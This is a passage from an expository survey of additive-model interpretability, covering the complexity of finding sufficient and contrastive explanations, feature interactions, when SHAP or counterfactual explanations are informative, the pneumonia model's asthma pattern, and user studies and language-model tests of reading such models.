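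Fixing the features with the largest losses leaves the smallest total loss among the rest, however many features are fixed. If that set isn't sufficient, no other set of the same size is, so the method finds a smallest sufficient reason. Changing features in the same order until the decision flips gives a smallest contrastive reason.

Finding the lowest value of each curve is the only step that can be slow. If a feature has few values, a program can try them all. For a spline, it checks the ends of each polynomial piece and the points where the slope is zero.

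A neural network's curve can be much harder to search, even with a single input. The hardness proof encodes a list of yes-or-no values as one number. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, which stands for yes, no, yes. The network recovers these values one at a time. Since 5 is at least 4, the first value is yes, and 1 remains. Since 1 is less than 2, the second is no, and since it is at least 1, the third is yes. Later layers check whether the values satisfy a logical formula, and the output crosses the cut-off only if they do. Finding out whether any value of this feature can change the decision therefore means finding out whether the formula has a solution. With 30 yes-or-no values, the curve could have a single spike among more than a billion possible positions, and a plot would almost certainly miss it.

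This is a worst case, and a network trained on patients' ages is unlikely to contain such a curve, but a plot can mislead in less extreme cases too. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data on home equity credit lines. In samples of the curves near one input, every feature except the first appeared to have only positive outputs, so fixing the first feature seemed to guarantee a positive decision. Between the sampled points, however, the second feature's curve fell low enough to reverse the decision.

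The method replaces sampling with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. For each curve, the method repeatedly halves the interval that contains the lowest value, and stops when the possible losses of different features no longer overlap. This puts the features in order, and a binary search then finds how many to fix. For 1,000 features, the binary search takes about ten checks of the whole model.

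Methods for ordinary neural networks usually start with all the features fixed and release them one at a time, as long as the decision remains certain. The result depends on the order. Suppose the score is 1.6 above the cut-off, releasing one feature could lower it by 1.4, and releasing each of three others could lower it by 0.5. Releasing the first feature leaves a margin of only 0.2, so the other three stay in the explanation. Releasing those three instead could lower the score by 1.5 in total, so only the first feature stays.

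#### Boosted trees

*Additive Models Explained* reports the same hardness for boosted trees as for neural networks, but its proof for sufficient and contrastive reasons contains an error. The proof determines a binary digit of a number by testing whether the number is at least the corresponding power of 2. This test fails for 4, which is 100 in binary, because 4 is at least 2 but its middle digit is 0.

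The hardness claim also fails. Trees that all split on the same single feature add up to a step function with at most one more step than there are splits. A program can check every step to find the lowest value, so these two tasks are as easy for explainable boosting machines with only main effects as they are for splines. Shapley values of the score are equally easy to compute, because they need only the average of each step function.

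#### Redundant features and Shapley values

Redundancy is the one task that is harder when features have few values. Suppose the other contributions can add up only to −2 or +2, the cut-off is 0, and age contributes between −0.5 and +0.5. Age is redundant because it never affects the decision, although its curve isn't flat. To detect this in general, a program has to check whether any combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the cut-off for age to matter, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. With splines and continuous features, the score takes every value between its lowest and highest, so unless the decision is always the same, a feature is redundant only if its curve is flat.

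Shapley values of the score are easy because a feature in a main-effects model adds the same amount whichever features came before it. Its Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution. (The paper's printed formula also divides by the number of features, but this is a slip, since the Shapley weights add up to 1.)

A feature's effect on the decision depends on how close the other features have brought the score to the cut-off. Calculating it therefore requires counting the combinations of feature values that pass the cut-off, and 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations. Rounding the contributions makes the counting easier. If scores lie between −10 and 10 and every contribution is a whole number of hundredths, there are only 2,001 possible totals, so a program can go through the features one at a time and keep a count for each total. The usual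 practice is to explain the score instead, which avoids the counting.

### Models with interactions

These results do not cover interactions, which *Additive Models Explained* leaves to future work. The fast method relies on finding the lowest value of each component function separately, and this fails when component functions share features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example with two pairs that share x₂. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are fixed at 1, and x₂ can be 0 or 1:

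| x₂ | Pair of x₁ and x₂ | Pair of x₂ and x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient reason for a positive decision. Adding the lowest value of each pair gives −4, but no input has that score, because x₂ would have to be 0 in one pair and 1 in the other.

Pairwise interactions can make the problem hard even if every feature is yes-or-no. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from the score for each pair on a list whose two features differ. Finding its lowest score means dividing the features into two groups so that as many listed pairs as possible are split between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. So at order 2, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is hard, although it is fast for models with only main effects.

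Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. Their theorem covers neural additive models of some fixed order, which they did not specify. The problem is hard because it involves searching over the sets of features to fix and, for each set, over all the ways the remaining features could change. Under standard assumptions, even a program that got instant answers to verification questions would need more of them than any fixed power of the model's size.

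They offer two ways around this. The first requires the decision to hold even if each component function could use its own value for a shared feature. The example above would fail this stricter test, so the explanation may include more features than necessary, but it is always sufficient. The second merges all groups that share features into blocks and treats each block as one component function. Blocks don't overlap, so the result is a true smallest sufficient reason. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest block, since the program has to consider every subset of its features.

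The second approach therefore suits models with few interactions. The pneumonia model's 10 pairs can link at most 11 features into one block, which has 2,048 subsets. If a model includes all 435 pairs of 30 features, those features form a single block with more than a billion subsets.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine datasets with order-2 models and compared them with two versions of the one-at-a-time method. Merging blocks gave the smallest average explanations on all nine. On the credit-line data, its explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62%, and took about 12 minutes each instead of 50 or more. Explanations with the stronger guarantee were usually faster to compute than the one-at-a-time explanations, but were smaller on only four datasets. For bike rentals, raising the order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930 but made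 the search much harder to finish.

These guarantees cover only inputs within a distance of 0.1 of the one explained, so an explanation with a fifth of the features may stop being sufficient if the other features change by more than that.

### When an explanation rules anything out

Many users never see the component functions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what such a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The November 2026 version of their paper defines this as follows:

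1. Start with every model the user considers possible. This set represents the user's background knowledge.
2. Keep the models that make the reported prediction for the input.
3. Of these, keep the models that would also produce the reported explanation.
4. Draw a random sample of other inputs, and compare the predictions that the models from steps 2 and 3 could make on them.

The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero probability that some model from step 2 can produce a pattern of predictions on the sample that no model from step 3 can. Otherwise, the explanation doesn't help the user rule out any behaviour on other inputs beyond what the prediction already ruled out.

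For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient (the slope with respect to each feature) and one prediction determine the whole model. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. From it, the user learns only that no split passes exactly through the input, which does not constrain the model's predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

Günther and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of explanation. SHAP here means exact Shapley values with marginal averages. An anchor is a rule, such as "age over 60 and income under 30,000", together with its precision. Precision is the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual is an input with the opposite decision.

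| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | The gradient has limits on its size and on how fast it changes, or the model is a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, if precision is below 100% | The tree has limited depth, or precision is 100% |
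| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any of these |

Nearest counterfactuals and anchors with 100% precision are informative for trees of any depth. A nearest counterfactual guarantees that every closer input gets the original decision, and such an anchor guarantees the same decision for every input its rule covers. However, programs usually search for a counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

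A sufficient reason guarantees the decision for every input that shares the fixed values. When features have few possible values, many other cases may share the fixed ones. With continuous features, an exact match has probability zero, so the guarantee may not apply to any other real case.

#### Deep and shallow trees

SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. With continuous features, a random sample almost never contains such inputs. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore have a tiny leaf with any output around each sampled input, and changing the tree's output in some other region can restore the average. The SHAP values stay the same, whatever the model predicts for the sample.

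A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has at most 8. A suitable sample can require all 8, so none remain for adjusting the average output. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, so the values and the prediction together reveal that average. The explanation therefore rules out the patterns of predictions on the sample that would require a different average.

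The positive result is weak in practice. Ruling out patterns can require a sample with at least about as many inputs as the tree has leaves, which is over a million at depth 20. The definition also counts an explanation as informative if it excludes a single pattern, however unlikely. The negative results are strict because they require certainty, while a doctor may reasonably consider some curves much more plausible than others. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic conclusions to future work, and say that an explanation must be informative to be useful but that this is not enough.

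### What knowing the order adds

Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models with only main effects, whose contributions it recovers, if the curves can be trees of any depth. The proof changes only the first feature's curve and leaves it as it was close to the explained input. Since every sampled input has a different value of the first feature, the new curve can produce any prediction for each of them. For example, a user who learns that an age of 86.0 years contributes +0.35 still knows nothing about the contribution of an age of 86.1.

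Knowing that a model has order 1 is therefore not enough. The paper doesn't treat higher orders, but a similar construction works for them if scores are unbounded. We can add to any model of order k a new curve for one feature that is zero around the explained input, averages zero overall, and takes whatever value is needed at each sampled input. This doesn't raise the order or change the SHAP values at the explained input, because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values.

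SHAP can be informative when the component functions are restricted. Günther and colleagues proved this for functions that are constant within the cells of a known grid, provided the data can fall in every cell. Although they don't say so, the same argument applies to boosting machines whose bins the user knows. A sample that includes every cell determines the whole model, and some of the possible models have different SHAP values.

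For polynomials, the useful limit is on the degree, which can exceed the order. For example, x₁¹⁰⁰ has order 1 but degree 100. In SPAM without rescaling, the highest degree equals the order. If the coefficients are also bounded, the paper's theorem on polynomials applies, and the gradient is informative.

The product x₁x₂ shows how much the order can add once the component functions are simple. Suppose a user knows that the features are yes-or-no and that the constant is 0, and sees the importance vector (½, ½) at (1, 1), measured from zero. At least three models fit:

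| Model | Order | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| x₁x₂ (AND) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (OR) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the user also knows that the model has order 1, only the first one remains possible, and the vector determines every prediction. If the order could be 2, the vector does not constrain the prediction at (0, 1) at all.

Counting unknowns extends this to larger models. With 30 yes-or-no features and a known constant, each component function, measured from zero, comes down to one number: its contribution when all its features are 1. Each importance vector supplies at most 30 numbers, so the minimum number of vectors needed to determine the model is:

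| Highest order | Unknown numbers | Importance vectors needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 465 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,525 | 151 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 35,791,395 |

For continuous features and trees of any depth, by contrast, Günther and colleagues proved that no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative.

The extra vectors are necessary because the interactions are divided. For the same 30 features, a single undivided list of contributions, taken where every feature is 1, contains all 465 numbers of an order-2 model and so determines its prediction for every input.

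## What people get right and wrong when they read these models

A reader can interpret a term of an additive model correctly and still use it to make a fatal decision. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the asthma term is negative, so a history of asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk of dying.

### The asthma pattern

Researchers had already seen this pattern in the mid-1990s. They were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules had produced the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

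The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of intensive care.

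The researchers rejected the neural network. They knew several ways to correct how it handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

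The 2015 additive model has the same asthma pattern, and Caruana and colleagues also found negative terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these too, but had not confirmed it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also lists heart disease. According to the summary, the 1990s team missed chest pain and heart disease because the earlier program had learned no rules about them.

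### Right for an insurer, wrong for a hospital

The model lowers the score of patients with asthma, and these patients did die less often with the care they received, but asthma does not protect people from dying of pneumonia. Reading the term off the model establishes only that the model lowers the score.

Suppose that 8% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, that 20% would die if sent home, and that 11% of other patients die. A model trained on these patients gives asthma a contribution about 0.35 lower than no asthma, which is the difference in log-odds between 8% and 11%. The 8% is the right figure for an insurer predicting deaths under current care, but a hospital deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs the 20%, which can't be learned from the data because no patients with asthma were sent home. Caruana (2022) makes this distinction in lecture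 slides, describing the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Testing the model on held-out patients does not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. Collecting better data would mean withholding treatment from some patients with asthma, which would be unethical. In their 2026 survey, Enouen and Liu warn that causal claims need causal assumptions, which most interpretability research lacks, and that people still naturally treat explanations as causal.

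Smaller details of the curves are just as hard to interpret. Predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, could explain the first jump, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But they also list overfitting, correlated features and interactions as possible causes of such details.

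The heart-rate curve can mislead in another way. In the data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data support the curve in that range. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which fits boosting-machine curves to features of genetic sequences, recommends finding where a curve changes and checking how many cases support each change. This check would expose the gap in the heart-rate curve but not the problem with asthma, because the asthma pattern is in the data.

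### Editing a term

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term without retraining the model. An editor can delete the term, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because every term averages to zero over the training data, deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

Redrawing the term requires a number that the data don't contain. In the invented example, asthma should contribute about 0.70 more than no asthma, the difference in log-odds between 20% and 11%. A real hospital doesn't know the 20%, so a medical expert has to estimate it. Test accuracy will probably fall after the correction, because most patients with asthma in the test data survived, so an editor can't use it to decide whether the correction is right.

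Removing the asthma column and retraining would be a weaker repair than deleting the asthma term after training. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also features, and if they are correlated with asthma, their retrained terms could absorb part of the same pattern. Deleting the term after training leaves the other terms unchanged, although they may already contain some of the pattern.

Interactions make editing harder. If a model also has a surface for age and asthma, deleting the asthma curve leaves that surface in place. In SPAM, whose pairs share a small set of directions, changing one direction alters many pairs. To change only one pair, an editor would have to add a separate correction for it.

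### Guessing what a bird classifier predicted

Caruana and colleagues judged for themselves that their model was readable. Dubey and colleagues tested SPAM's explanations on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw explanations from only one model:

1. The participant studied photographs of eight birds. The model had classified four as species A and four as species B, and each photograph came with the seven most important terms behind the prediction.
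2. The participant then saw explanations for five new birds, without the photographs, and guessed whether the model had predicted A or B. Going back to the examples was allowed.
3. Dubey and colleagues excluded everyone who got the first bird wrong, and averaged the accuracy of the rest over the other four birds.

There were 150 participants for each model, and the task took about three minutes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

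| Explanation | Mean accuracy | Correct guesses out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SPAM, single features and pairs | 0.71 | 2.84 |
| Linear model | 0.67 | 2.68 |
| Neural network explained by LIME | 0.65 | 2.60 |

SPAM's lead over LIME is unlikely to be chance, with a p-value of 0.0002. The evidence for a lead over the linear model is weaker. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.038, but its test statistic of 1.666 corresponds to about 0.048. A two-sided test, which also allows for SPAM being worse, gives about 0.10. The difference is also small, at about one extra correct guess per 25 birds.

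The exclusion rule was meant to remove people who performed poorly, but half of those who guess at random get the first bird right and stay in. The rule also inflates the averages. If half the participants understand the explanations and are right 90% of the time, while the other half guess, overall accuracy is 70%, but accuracy among those who get the first bird right is 76%. The rule also removes more people from a condition whose explanations are harder to understand, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. Reporting the results for all 150 participants would have avoided these problems.

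SPAM's explanations also contained more information. On average, 3.1 of the seven terms were pairs, so participants saw about ten mentions of bird attributes instead of seven. Dubey and colleagues anticipated this objection and varied the length of the SPAM and LIME explanations. For both methods, accuracy was highest at seven terms and fell when explanations were longer. This only partly answers the objection, because lengthening a list adds less important terms, whereas a pair adds a second attribute to a term already among the most important.

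A neural network had predicted the attributes from the photographs, so an explanation might include one of its errors, such as a grey wing on a brown bird. The explanation would still correctly describe how SPAM got from the attributes to the species, but not how the whole system got from the photograph to the species. Participants could not notice such errors in the test because they no longer saw the photographs.

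The task may also have required little understanding of interactions. One of the five pairs of species was the Baltimore oriole, a small orange and black songbird, and the Pacific loon, a grey and white diving bird. A participant who saw "orange breast" in the list could guess the species without considering how attributes combine. The study did not test whether participants could predict the model's output after an attribute changed, the task for which knowing the interactions helps most.

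Each condition also used a different model, so the result may reflect how the models classify birds as well as how their explanations are written. A cleaner comparison would explain the same SPAM predictions twice, once with each pair's contribution kept whole and once with it split between the pair's features.

### Data scientists and misplaced trust

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who build models for a living. The researchers compared InterpretML's plots for an additive model of single-feature curves with SHAP plots for a boosted-tree model of similar accuracy. Both models used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

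In the first study, 11 data scientists explored the data, a model and one set of plots. Kaur and colleagues had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in predicted income. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One participant saw the spike, did not know the reason for it, and concluded that it made sense. Three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that a job category appeared under several names. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

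The second study surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw explanations with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. Participants who saw scrambled names were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all conditions, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

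In an additive model, the score is one feature's contribution in log-odds. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the score axis of the single-feature plots, and only 5.6% could do so for the plots of individual predictions. Nearly half completely misunderstood the single-feature plots, often mistaking the score for the prediction itself or for the person's actual income category.

Participants who used the additive plots still answered more factual questions correctly than those who used the SHAP plots. They also felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. When the names were scrambled, they were more sceptical of the model than SHAP users were. The two groups saw different models and different plot designs, so the study can't show that the additive form caused these differences. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and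 were more reluctant to deploy the model.

The unflattering results are more convincing because three of the researchers, Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins and Rich Caruana, helped develop InterpretML. Most professionals could not say what the vertical axis meant, even though the plots showed single-feature curves, the simplest component functions.

### Managers reading heat maps

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) showed people heat maps of feature pairs as well as curves for single features. The 108 participants had at least two years of management experience and played the role of managers at a bike-rental company. After a tutorial on reading both kinds of plot, they looked at several boosting machines with one to three interactions each and rated how helpful the models were. Each participant then wrote five insights for the company from one model.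 About half received a model that a program chose to suit their earlier ratings, and the others received one at random.

Participants rated the plots as very useful, with averages of 5.98 and 5.97 in the two groups, apparently on a seven-point scale. Their insights scored much lower, averaging 1.82 with a matched model and 1.88 with a random one, out of a possible 6 points for detail, use of business context and complexity. Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that interpretability was high in both groups, but acknowledge that most insights merely described the plots.

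One of the better insights quoted from the experiment was that rentals peak at 8–9 a.m. and 5–6 p.m. because of commuters. The quoted part does not mention that these peaks occur on working days, although the interaction between hour and working day is among the strongest in bike-rental data. The experiment can't show whether people read the heat maps correctly, because the insight task had no right answers and the results do not separate models with one interaction from those with three.

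### Language models as readers

Language models can read component functions as lists of numbers. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, converted 31 curves to text and asked two OpenAI models questions with known answers:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
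| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of the 9 were close to that. Both models are now old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a whole model by summarising one curve at a time and then combining the summaries. The pneumonia model was 43,592 tokens (words or parts of words) long, too long for GPT-4 to read at once, but its longest curve was only 2,345. This method suits main effects because each curve is complete without the others. If the model has interactions, a summary of the age curve would leave out the effects age has in combination with other features.

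When asked to find something surprising in the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, GPT-4 pointed out that predicted risk falls at very high levels. It suggested that the model may have had too few such patients to learn from, or that these patients may receive more aggressive care, which also explains the asthma pattern. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful, but the curve alone cannot show which explanation is right.

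A language model may also answer from general knowledge without using the curve. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used to test explanations can bypass them. Bordt and colleagues checked for this by swapping the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the score, and called the result counterintuitive. Its answers also changed to match when they inverted the curves of a model that identifies iris flowers. These are two examples, and Bordt and colleagues describe the evidence as far from conclusive.

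In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem by using artificial data with unnamed features, so a language model has no outside knowledge about them. They fit a model, give its printed description to GPT-4o, and ask it questions such as what the model predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given prediction. They wrote 200 such tests. They then had coding agents repeatedly redesign models to predict well and pass 43 of the tests, and kept the other 157 to check the results.

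| Model | Share of the 157 tests passed | Prediction rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM (designed by an agent) | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (designed by an agent) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Small decision tree | 0.66 | 0.60–0.82 |

The scores depend on how a model is printed as well as on what it computes. In one example, GPT-4o answered three questions using a linear model's formula but failed to find the input that would produce a prediction of 8.5, although the formula contains everything needed. A description that suits GPT-4o may suit people poorly, and Singh and colleagues designed theirs for software agents. When they gave the new models to four data-analysis agents, the agents' benchmark scores, as judged by a language model, rose by 8% to 73%.

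### Interactions among three or more features

None of the studies with people included an interaction among three or more features, and how well people read such interactions appears to be untested. The language-model tests come closest to testing this. Of Singh and colleagues' 200 tests, 37 involve complicated functions, some with interactions, but the overall scores combine these with tasks as simple as naming the most important feature.

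Dubey and colleagues conclude that higher-order interactions reduce interpretability in practice and that pairs are the "sweet spot". They tested accuracy at several orders, but the only SPAM explanations they showed to people were of order 2. Those explanations did better than the linear model's, so their only comparison of explanations across orders favored the higher order. Earlier in the paper, they call it evident that models become uninterpretable beyond pairs. Enouen and Liu also state in their survey, without testing it, that higher orders make a model harder to interpret.

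The claim that people can read pairwise interactions is hardly better supported. Lou and colleagues, Caruana and colleagues, and *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* all base it on heat maps. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu more cautiously write that pairs are "still seen as" interpretable for this reason. Seeing the numbers in a heat map may not be enough to understand them. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study could see the curves, but very few could accurately describe what the score axis showed.

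A triple of yes-or-no features may well be easier for people to read than a heat map of two continuous features. The triple has only eight values, which fit in a small table. In a list like the one Dubey and colleagues used, it would take up a single line, such as "grey wing, hooked beak and white belly". Triples of continuous features are probably harder to read than pairs, since each one needs a series of heat maps.
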